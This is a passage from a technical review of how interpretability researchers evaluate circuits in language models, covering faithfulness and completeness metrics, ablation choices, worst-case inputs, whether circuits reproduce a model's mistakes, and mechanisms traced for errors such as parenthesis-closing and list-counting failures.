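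Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that both integrals count circuits with 50 to 51% of the components as much as those with 1 to 2%, although almost any ranking of components has recovered the behaviour by the halfway point. They propose averaging over sizes on a logarithmic scale and capping each score at 1. This rewards small circuits, but the cap has a drawback for imperfect models. A circuit that scores 3.48 gets the same credit as one that scores 1, so readers can no longer use the overshoot as a warning.

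CMD relies on the same averages as $F$, so it also fails to detect errors that cancel out. A circuit like the 0.6 component, whose errors cancel to give a score of 1, adds nothing to CMD.

### Comparing input by input

KL divergence avoids this cancellation. It compares the circuit's probabilities with the model's on each input before averaging, and it is never negative, so a mismatch on one input cannot offset a mismatch on another. It also does not divide by a gap that might vanish. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses it to measure faithfulness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, mentions the complaint that it gives too much weight to words unrelated to the task.

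A simpler measure is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give the same answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* uses a measure of this kind, where the answer is the highest-scored option from a fixed list, such as the two names in IOI.

The table applies these measures to the toy model, assuming that the two answers are the only possible outputs. The third column gives $F$ when the logit difference is the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of the other answer.

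| Circuit | $F$ | $F$ with the model's answers as labels | Average KL divergence | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Sound part (0.6 and 1.4) | 3.33 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 80% |
| 0.6 component | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 80% |
| 1.4 component and interfering part | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Empty circuit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | Tied on every input |

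The standard ratio ranks the two middle circuits in the wrong order. The circuit made of the 1.4 component and the interfering part gives the model's answer on all ten inputs, including the two errors, yet it scores zero because its logit differences (+0.4 on eight inputs and −1.6 on two) average to zero. Using the model's answers as labels corrects the order, but a score near 1 still doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. The sound part scores 1.20, which is fairly close to 1, but reproduces neither error.

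KL divergence also ranks the two correctly, but only by 0.04 to 0.07. The 0.6 component's divergence is 0.29 on the inputs the model gets wrong and 0.02 on the others, and the average mostly reflects the others. KL divergence has no fixed scale either. When a model's probabilities are close to even, almost any circuit with weak preferences will have a low divergence, so it helps to compare a circuit's divergence with the empty circuit's. In the toy model, the sound part has a higher divergence than the empty circuit.

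Agreement is easy to interpret but ignores how strongly the circuit prefers an answer. It can also be high just because the model is usually right, so later work scores the model's right and wrong answers separately.

### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness depends on what a circuit does when it runs alone. Completeness is about whether anything that matters has been left outside it. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it stays close to the full model when the same components are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

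$$\left| m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \right|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$ and $M \setminus K$ is the full model without $K$.

This is why a complete circuit has to include harmful components. If the circuit is only the sound part of the toy model, removing that part from both the circuit and the full model leaves the circuit empty, with a logit difference of 0. The full model still has its interfering part, so its average logit difference is −1.4 and it gets all ten inputs wrong. The two match only if the circuit also includes the interfering part.

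A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to check, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues note that testing only a few can be unreliable. Many studies now remove the whole circuit from the model and measure what is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) checks that the remainder behaves like a model with everything ablated. The ideal faithfulness ratio for the remainder is 0. Removing the sound part of the toy model gives −2.33, and a negative score is a sign that opposing parts remain.

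Cancellation can make both tests misleading. The 0.6 component passes Wang and colleagues' test for every subset, and removing it leaves a remainder whose average is exactly 0. Both tests therefore count it as a faithful and complete circuit, though it explains none of the errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead measures the remainder's accuracy, which should be near zero if the circuit was necessary. Here it would be 80%, so the component would fail this test.

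Circuits are also often incomplete because they leave out backup components. Niels and Iván, in a post on the forum LessWrong, point out that a circuit with only the main component is faithful, but removing that component disables the circuit and leaves the full model unharmed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs just one of several interchangeable connections, so a search for small, faithful circuits tends to drop the others.

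In GPT-2 small, backups can hide the importance of the main components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the name mover heads had an effect of only 0.14 on the logit difference, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When they also held downstream heads at their original values in some of the runs, so that those heads could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

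Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. In Wang and colleagues' version, each component $v$ must have some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ after $K$ substantially changes the circuit's behaviour. The change may be in either direction, so the interfering part of the toy model counts as necessary even though removing it raises the average by 1.4.

A circuit can pass a check of its components one at a time and still contain unnecessary ones. Niels and Iván give the example of a component that does the whole task, plus two others that always output +1 and −1. Removing either of these two alone makes the result wrong, so all three count as necessary, but removing both changes nothing because their outputs cancel. Stricter definitions avoid this problem by considering groups of components, but sampling is not enough to check whether a circuit meets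 them. Many studies instead just report the share of the network's edges that the circuit contains.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) how much these scores depend on the details of the test. Their main example was the IOI circuit, whose 87% score Wang and colleagues had calculated as a simple ratio with no baseline. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, and also the circuit's own heads at word positions where those heads had no assigned role.

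Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100%. This is worrying because edges at specific positions are the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Using values from another sentence instead of averages and ablating at every word position each lowered the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. The score was also higher for sentences that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than for those that name the recipient first.

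The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then divided. Miller and colleagues divided for each sentence and then averaged, which gave a considerably higher score. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as one would expect if the model's own logit difference on them was close to zero. Dividing first can also lower the score, as in the toy model, where the sound part's score falls from 3.33 to 1.20.

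Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation is part of what defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained. One of its edges carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge if the ablation substitutes zeros, which destroy the position information, but need not if it substitutes values from another input, which preserve it. Three search methods that had seemed to make mistakes on two such models recovered the circuits perfectly once the search and the reference circuits used the same kind of ablation.

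Later work has confirmed the problem and found that it also affects automated methods. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* scored four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under three kinds of ablation. One of these, optimal ablation, replaces each component with a constant learned to keep the output as close as possible to the model's.

| IOI circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
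| Found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit's score is much closer to 1 than the Edge Pruning circuit's, but under resample ablation the order reverses. This is partly because the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits were chosen for scoring at least 0.85 under resample ablation, which gives them an advantage on that measure. Still, the same circuit scores 1.002 under one type of ablation and 1.486 under the other, and a reader who saw only one column couldn't tell.

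Zero ablation can raise a circuit's faithfulness score by removing parts of the model that interfere with the task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) examined attention heads in Llama models working in several languages. For some languages in the larger model, keeping a comparison set of heads and zeroing the others preserved accuracy better than keeping the proposed circuit. Yet removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have helped by switching off interference.

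Faithfulness scores still depend on the form of the sentences too. Rai and colleagues used EAP to find an IOI circuit from sentences that name the recipient first. With 5% of GPT-2's edges, the circuit scored −0.12 on sentences of that form and 0.20 on sentences that name the subject first. Miller and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction. Seth and colleagues respond to such findings by reporting results for several ablations side by side. MIB instead fixes the substitute for every input, which makes methods comparable but means the results depend on those substitutes.

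### Worst-case inputs

All these scores are averages. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested how badly three circuits found by hand can do on particular inputs. It paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 substitute inputs and computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for each pair.

| Task | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
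|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The date circuit performed best, giving the same top answer as the model even on its ten worst pairs. Its largest divergences had a predictable cause, because a war that began in a year ending in 94 has few possible end years, while one that began in the substitute year, ending in 01, has nearly the full range.

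The IOI circuit's worst cases often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but did not trace those parts. Seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation used the same substitute, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word was not in the original input.

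This test was harsh because the substitute sentence could differ from the original in its place and object as well as its names. In earlier evaluations of the IOI circuit, only the names differed. Some of the divergence therefore reflects information the circuit was never meant to supply, and the high averages are hard to compare with those from other studies.

The circuit could also diverge from the model more on a new input than on any input in the sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to bound a percentile of the divergence instead of its maximum. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Even then, the circuit could be arbitrarily far from the model on up to 1% of inputs. If a model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of inputs, as GPT-2 small does on IOI,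 those inputs could include all its mistakes.

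## Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

Most of the circuits that researchers have tested for this reproduce a much smaller share of a model's mistakes than of its right answers. The main evidence comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, published in September 2026, in which Zhang, Geng and colleagues scored circuits separately on the inputs a model gets right and the inputs it gets wrong. With $r(x)$, $M(x)$ and $C(x)$ again standing for the correct answer, the model's answer and the circuit's, the two scores are

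$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr\big[C(x) = M(x) \mid M(x) = r(x)\big], \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr\big[C(x) = M(x) \mid M(x) \neq r(x)\big]$$

Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives. When the model is wrong, a correct answer or a different wrong answer from the circuit counts as a disagreement.

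Overall agreement is an average of the two scores, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong. GPT-2 small picked the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences, so error agreement has a weight of less than 1%. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of these sentences and reproduce none of its mistakes.

### The tasks and the circuits

Error agreement can be measured only where a model makes enough errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out the date-range task, on which GPT-2 small's top answer is always valid, and two benchmark tasks with only five and seven errors in the test data. They kept IOI and added a "docstring" task, in which a four-layer transformer made only of attention heads receives a Python function with a half-finished description of its arguments and predicts the name of the next argument. About 35% of its predictions are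 wrong.

The other six settings come from the MIB benchmark. Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B answer multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge, Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers questions from ARC-Challenge, and Llama also does subtraction. Each of these settings has 56 to 271 test errors. The model and the circuit choose from a fixed list of answers: two names for IOI, 14 argument names for docstrings, the answer letters for ARC, and the numbers 0 to 99 for subtraction.

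For IOI, they tested the 26-head circuit found by hand and circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. For docstrings, they tested an eight-head circuit found by hand, two ACDC circuits and one from EAP-IG. All the automated searches on these two tasks used KL divergence from the full model, so their objective did not explicitly favour right answers, and their data included the model's errors.

| Circuit | $F$, mean ablation | Correct agreement, mean | Error agreement, mean | Correct agreement, resample | Error agreement, resample |
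|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| Docstring, by hand | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstring, ACDC (52 edges) | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% | 59.0% | 42.0% |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 56.3% |
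| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

Under mean ablation, the four IOI circuits reproduce 97.3 to 99.5% of GPT-2 small's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit has a high faithfulness ratio $F$ of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the errors, whereas choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half. On the other 85% of the sentences the model gets wrong, the circuit gives the correct name.

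The circuit's accuracy is close to the model's, but most of its mistakes are different. In 100,000 sentences, it would share about 134 of the model's 884 errors and get roughly 500 sentences wrong that the model gets right.

Even under optimal ablation, which uses fitted constants, the hand-found IOI circuit keeps almost all of the model's correct answers but reproduces only 10.0% of its errors.

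The docstring results are more mixed. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces 69.4% of the model's errors, slightly more than the 65.6% of right answers it keeps. This is a counterexample to any claim that circuits must lose errors, and docstring is a harder test than IOI because the circuit has to pick the same wrong name out of 13. Under optimal ablation, though, the same circuit keeps 89.9% of right answers and only 60.0% of errors. A small gap between these two rates can also result from losing right answers. Switching the hand-found circuit from mean to resample ablation narrows its gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, almost entirely because the share of right answers it keeps falls by 30 points.

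Ranking the four docstring circuits by $F$ under mean ablation gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by error agreement. Four circuits are too few to establish a rule, but someone choosing among these by $F$ would have rejected the one that reproduces the most errors.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Circuits can keep a smaller share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones even when errors are common in the search data. Gemma gets 38.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions in the search data wrong, and an EAP-IG circuit with 1% of the model's edges keeps 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The smaller ACDC docstring circuit has a gap of 37.6 points, although about a third of its search data were errors. In the IOI searches, errors may be lost because they were so rare, since GPT-2 small gets only 135 of the 13,000 sentences wrong.

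Including more errors in the search data does help circuits reproduce the model's mistakes on IOI. In a separate experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues began with circuits that averaged 98.7% correct agreement and 9.3% error agreement. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers raised error agreement to 44.2% but lowered correct agreement to 91.4%.

They also tried giving the existing errors more weight, so that these made up half of the KL divergence the search was meant to keep low. Error agreement rose to 37.0% and correct agreement fell to 91.0%, which narrowed the gap between them from 89 points to 54. At GPT-2 small's error rate, the reweighted circuit would match about 245 more errors per 100,000 sentences but lose about 7,600 right answers.

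A more serious possibility is that models tend to make errors when they are nearly undecided. Suppose a model gives "John" a probability of 0.30 and "Mary" 0.28, while a circuit reverses these two probabilities and matches the model on every other word. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.0014, but their answers differ. If most errors were like this, any small difference between circuit and model would remove a large share of them, without the circuit being biased towards right answers.

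Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a right answer whose margin (the gap between the model's top two options) was within 0.1 logits of the error's. They found a match for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. If small margins fully explained why the circuit agrees with the model less often on errors, agreement would be just as low on the matched right answers.

For the hand-found IOI circuit, the gap between the shares of right answers and errors it keeps barely drops when the two are matched by margin. Under mean ablation, the circuit keeps 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. The EAP-IG circuit's gap shrinks more, from 46.4 points to 21.6 under resample ablation, so margins account for more than half of it. Some gap remains in all twelve combinations of IOI circuit and ablation.

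On the science questions, margins explain more of the gap. A circuit with 2% of Llama's edges keeps 80.0% of its right answers on ARC-Challenge, but only 46.7% of those with margins as small as the errors'. The circuit agrees with Llama on 54.9% of the errors, so the gap reverses after matching by margin. Gemma on ARC-Easy still has gaps of 15.3 to 21.2 points after matching, for circuits with 5, 10 and 20% of the edges. Yet its score on CMD, the benchmark's measure of distance between circuit and model, is 0.04, where zero is perfect. For subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors could be matched with right answers of similar margin, which is too few to support a conclusion.

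The substitute values might also keep circuits from reproducing the model's errors, since averages over ordinary sentences may remove whatever causes those errors. Taking the substitutes from sentences that the model gets wrong raises error agreement on IOI, but so does the much cruder change of adding a constant to the repeated name's logit. Every IOI error consists of choosing the repeated name, so any change that favours that name recovers some errors. The constant recovered at least as many errors as the special substitutes, with about the same loss of right answers. This comparison slightly favours the constant, because its size was tuned on right answers from the test data, but it leaves little reason to think that the substitutes restored anything specific to the errors.

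In one setting, a correction of this kind improved both scores. A small Qwen circuit for ARC-Challenge reproduced 38.5% of the model's errors and 59.3% of its right answers on 169 held-out questions. After Zhang and colleagues added a fitted constant to the score of each answer letter, the circuit reproduced 62.8% and 70.3%. Its mismatch with the model therefore came partly from a skewed preference among the letters. The constants improve the circuit's predictions but don't identify which missing components caused the skew.

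### Adding the missing parts of the IOI circuit

If identifiable parts of GPT-2 small cause its errors, adding those parts back to the circuit should reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the IOI circuit that had been found by hand. Its 26 nodes are attention heads at particular word positions, such as a name mover head at the last token. They considered adding any of the model's 144 heads at any of 25 positions, which gives 3,574 possible additions after excluding the 26 nodes already in the circuit. They kept the MLP layers on throughout, as in the original work.

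Testing every combination was out of the question, so the search used gradients to rank the additions and then tested the most promising ones properly, singly and in groups. It chose the circuit $C$ with the highest value of

$$A_{\text{err}}(C) - 8\,\max\!\big(0,\; A_{\text{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\text{ok}}(C) - 0.005\big) - \lambda\, P(C)$$

where $C_0$ is the original circuit, $P(C)$ is the average number of extra head outputs per sentence, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty on size. The circuit could lose half a percentage point of correct agreement for free. After that, each further point lost cost as much as eight points of error agreement. The search used 42,584 sentences with 463 model errors. A final stage used another 17,416 sentences to select among the candidates and remove additions that contributed little.

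The extended circuit has 63 extra nodes. On 26,000 sentences held back for testing, GPT-2 small makes 225 errors. The original circuit reproduces 32 of them (14.2%) and the extended circuit reproduces 169 (75.1%). On the sentences GPT-2 small gets right, agreement with the model falls from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 0.41 points. The extended circuit matches 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement improves only slightly. In a further check on 5,200 new sentences, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 points, more than the half point the search had allowed.

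Almost any addition of this size helps somewhat. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3 and 41.3% of the errors. Their median of 29.3% is about twice the original circuit's figure, so perhaps a quarter of the improvement comes from including more of the model. The chosen extension did far better than the best random one, and it also beat a constant push towards the repeated name, which reached 20.4% with correct agreement held at 98.93%. The added nodes, unlike the special substitutes, therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

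The improvement also holds under resample ablation, although the search used only mean ablation. Error agreement rises from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. Since both scores rise, the extension is unlikely to work only because of a quirk in the averages used for mean ablation.

The additions make the circuit more complex, increasing it from 26 nodes to 89, and it still reproduces only three quarters of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues looked for the routes by which the new nodes as a group change the answer, rather than assigning each one a role as Wang and colleagues had done for the original heads.

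### How the added nodes change the answer

One of the errors occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The extended circuit also gives "Courtney", but the original circuit gives "Sara". In both circuits, the name mover heads select which name to copy by matching a query against keys, and the nodes added in the extended circuit affect both the query and the keys.

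The larger effect is on the queries. The S-inhibition heads send a signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. In the extended circuit, information about the object ("a bone") changes this signal, and the name movers attend more to that name. Zhang and colleagues patched the altered signal from the extended circuit into the name movers' queries in the original one, leaving keys and values unchanged. The original circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The parts of the original circuit can therefore produce these mistakes without any new machinery for choosing a name, as long as they receive the altered signal.

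To check that the object matters, the researchers ran each sentence with its object changed to "snack". They then ran the circuit on the original sentence, changing only what the added heads read at the object's position, which they took from the "snack" run. This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the test with the S-inhibition heads fixed at their earlier outputs, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, but in the other 39 cases it must also act by another route. The experiment does not show which property of a bone misleads the model.

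This also suggests why the original circuit misses so many errors. The procedure that Wang and colleagues describe does not use the object, and averages over sentences with many different objects contain no information about which object is in a particular sentence.

The effect on the keys is smaller. Five first-layer heads act at the position of the correct name and, together with later MLP layers, change the key that the name movers compare with their query. The name movers then retrieve the correct name less, while the negative name movers, which lower the score of whatever they attend to, retrieve it more. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching keys at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 errors can arise through either route alone.

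Wang and colleagues left the keys out of their analysis because they reasonably guessed that a name so early in the sentence would not yet carry much task-specific information. This simplification seems to do little harm for most sentences. Their circuit already included two of the five first-layer heads as duplicate token heads at the second mention of the repeated name, but not at the correct name's position, where they have a different effect.

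Other work supports the link between IOI failures and the object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences with eight objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. Across five random samples, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93%. Their overall error rate of 20% cannot be compared with the 0.9% above, because they let the model continue freely and counted any word other than the correct name as a failure. They also found an internal feature that is active almost only when "the keys" appears, but removing it did not restore the right answers. The patching experiments therefore matter more than the correlation, since something can correlate strongly with failure without causing it.

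The object can also make a circuit's answer differ from its model's when the model is right. In the ten worst IOI cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, GPT-2 small always gives the correct name, but the circuit's top answer is usually "them". Several of these cases are about kisses and necklaces.

### Error agreement as a test

A fully faithful circuit has to share its model's mistakes, so high error agreement is necessary, but it is not sufficient because a circuit can produce the same wrong answer through a different computation. In a task with only two options, such as IOI, there is only one wrong answer, so a circuit that errs on the same input as the model must give the same answer. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish necessary from sufficient evidence, and they limit their case study to one reference circuit and the extension they found for it. Nobody has yet shown that the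 errors missing from the docstring or science-question circuits can be recovered to the same extent.

Low error agreement is acceptable when a circuit is meant only to explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name, but it is a problem when people use the circuit to diagnose failures. The hand-found circuit gives the right answer on most of the sentences where GPT-2 small fails, so studying the circuit on those sentences cannot explain what went wrong.

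Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the test inputs once, by whether the full model is right, and using the same division for every circuit and ablation. They say reports should give the agreement score for each group, the number of inputs in each group, the size of the circuit and the ablation used. Where a method can produce circuits of many sizes, they suggest plotting both scores against size, because a gap between the scores at one size may close at another. They also propose recording how often the circuit gives any wrong answer, whether or not it matches the model's, on the inputs the model gets wrong. If a circuit reproduces 40% of a model's errors and is wrong on 70% of the same inputs, it gives a different wrong answer on 30% and the right answer on the other 30%.

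Common practice makes these numbers hard to obtain. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues keep only IOI sentences that the model gets right, which leaves error agreement undefined. Seth and colleagues check their toolkit on 256 IOI sentences, which would contain about two errors at an error rate of 0.9%. They also compare the heads each method finds with those in the hand-found circuit, which is a sensible check for bugs but would not reward a method for finding the extra heads responsible for errors.

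Reviewers have started to acknowledge the problem in general terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that even when a circuit captures the main mechanism, components outside it may still matter for edge cases.

### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

The closest follow-up appeared in October 2026, but it is not an independent check because all six of its authors had also worked on the September study. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether a better search would be enough. They took pairs of equal-sized circuits and compared each circuit's score on the usual faithfulness measure with how often it gave the model's own answer, mistakes included, on new inputs. If the circuit that agrees less with the model scores better, a search guided by that score can find the other circuit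 and still discard it.

Across four tasks in pretrained language models, KL divergence under resample ablation favoured the worse circuit in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC or one that learns a mask over edges). Scores based on logits or probabilities favoured the worse circuit about as often.

Many of these reversals are small, and some may be sampling noise. The circuit with the better score was worse by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, and most tasks had only 300 test answers per circuit, so one point is three answers. Under zero ablation the losses were larger, averaging almost 12 points for the mask-learning method.

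Geng and colleagues suspect that ablation causes these reversals, because it changes the inputs that the remaining components receive. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the substituted values. To test this, they picked 100 reversals that appeared in both their validation and test data, and restored the full model's values on some of the connections outside the two circuits. In 96 cases, this gave the better circuit the better score. The test was lenient, because they tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and needed only one to work on both sets of data. Restored values may also supply information that the circuit could not compute, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnostic rather than a new score.

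Their measure of agreement does not separate the model's right and wrong answers. The hand-found IOI circuit scores 99.0% on 100 test sentences. If GPT-2 small makes errors on these sentences as rarely as it did in the September study, about one of its 100 answers is wrong, and the circuit could fail to reproduce that error and still score 99%.

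## Which failures have been traced to particular mechanisms?

Researchers have traced several kinds of error to particular parts of a network, and the cause of an error affects what a circuit can explain. In some networks, parts that favour the right answer are outweighed by other parts, as in the IOI errors that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* traced. Other networks have only a crude method, which works the same way on every input and fails on those it does not suit. A network may also have no method for the task, in which case a circuit can only explain what the network does instead.

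A good account of a failure should let someone predict which inputs the model will get wrong. The account is more credible if changing the mechanism removes the error without causing new ones, although such a repair can work even if the account is wrong.

### Closing parentheses: a good mechanism outvoted

The line of code `print(str(str(454` needs three closing parentheses. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave prompts like this to seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models have a single token for each run of one, two, three or four closing parentheses, so the task is to choose one of four tokens. All seven models were almost perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses, but most did badly when it was four.

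To find out why, Rai and colleagues measured what each attention head and MLP neuron adds directly to the final scores. They converted each component's output into logits as if it were the model's whole final state, a technique called the logit lens. A component was correct on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as each of the other three. They treated a component as part of a sound mechanism if it was correct at least 70% of the time on more than one of the four versions of the task. They required more than one version because a head that always favours three parentheses is right every time on the version that needs three, even though it fails on the others.

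Only 7 of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b passed, and only 4 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. One CodeLlama head was almost 100% accurate on all four versions, while the full model averaged 96%. Most of the other components that influence the choice are accurate on one version or none, and they often raise the scores of right and wrong tokens together. Rai and colleagues call these mechanisms faulty and argue that errors occur when the faulty mechanisms have a larger combined effect than the sound ones, much as in the toy model described earlier.

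To test the idea, they ranked heads first by how many versions of the task each handled well, and then by how reliably it raised the right token and only that token. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses.

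Side effects were small where Rai and colleagues could measure them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, strengthening 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9%, Pythia-6.9b's from 10.4% to 11.0% and Llama2-7b's from 11.6% to 17.1%. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 points. The GPT-2 models score zero on HumanEval even without the change, so the test can't be used to check whether the largest repair, in GPT-2 XL, harmed other abilities.

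The repair shows that GPT-2 XL already had the components it needed. It is weaker evidence of what was going wrong, because it left the faulty components in place. It also does not identify which heads are important, since in Pythia-6.9b two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%.

The account also does poorly at predicting which models will fail. The table lists each model's accuracy on four parentheses and the number of its heads that are at least 70% accurate on that version.

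| Model | Accuracy on three | Accuracy on four | Heads accurate on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 15 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 4 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 2 |

GPT-2 XL has the largest number of accurate heads but never gets the answer right, while Pythia has only two and usually does. This is consistent with the claim that bad components can outweigh good ones, but predicting when that happens would require measuring how strongly each group affects the output, not just counting heads. It is also unexplained why strengthening the heads repaired GPT-2 Medium but not GPT-2 small, since the two models' heads are similar in number and selectivity.

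Rai and colleagues also tried strengthening heads from circuits they had found by patching. For four parentheses, they had circuits for only CodeLlama and Pythia. Their procedure starts from prompts the model answers correctly and measures how much patching a head lowers the probability of the right token or raises that of another, so it cannot be used where accuracy is zero. They write that this limit applies to patching itself, but a search that targets the model's own answers could still be run and might have identified the heads responsible for the error.

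Even when a circuit was known, its heads were sometimes the wrong ones to strengthen. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was about 100% when its ten best heads were strengthened, but fell to 4% when five circuit heads that act earlier in the prompt were strengthened as well. These five heads matter to the task, but later components use their outputs and may not work properly when those outputs are larger.

### Counting lists: the same error with different causes

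Larger models can also give a wrong answer while the right one is present inside them. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the items in bracketed lists of length 3 to 15. Qwen 2.5 32B often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd. In one comparison, it was right on every list of ten items but only 5% of lists of eleven. Gemma 2 27B made the same kind of mistake, but 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers on lists of common words were too low.

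Ait Hou and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple formula for estimating the true count from a model's internal state just before it answers. When the models were wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts. The information therefore survives until late in the computation. But a probe can recover information that the model does not use, so this is weaker evidence of a sound mechanism than finding a head that directly promotes the right token.

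In Qwen, the switch to the wrong number seemed to come mostly from a late MLP layer. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied that layer's output by −0.5, reversing and halving its effect. This corrected 20% of Qwen 32B's wrong answers on odd-length lists and 25% of Qwen 14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma 27B's. In Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Pushing the models' internal state in a chosen direction corrected more errors, but cut Gemma's accuracy on lists it had previously got right from 100% to 35%.

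Many of Qwen's failures can be predicted from whether the list length is odd, but that rule comes from observing its answers, not from the mechanism. The rule also doesn't carry over reliably to related models. For example, Gemma 2 9B doesn't share the larger Gemma's preference for even numbers.

### Arithmetic: narrow rules that sometimes add up to too little

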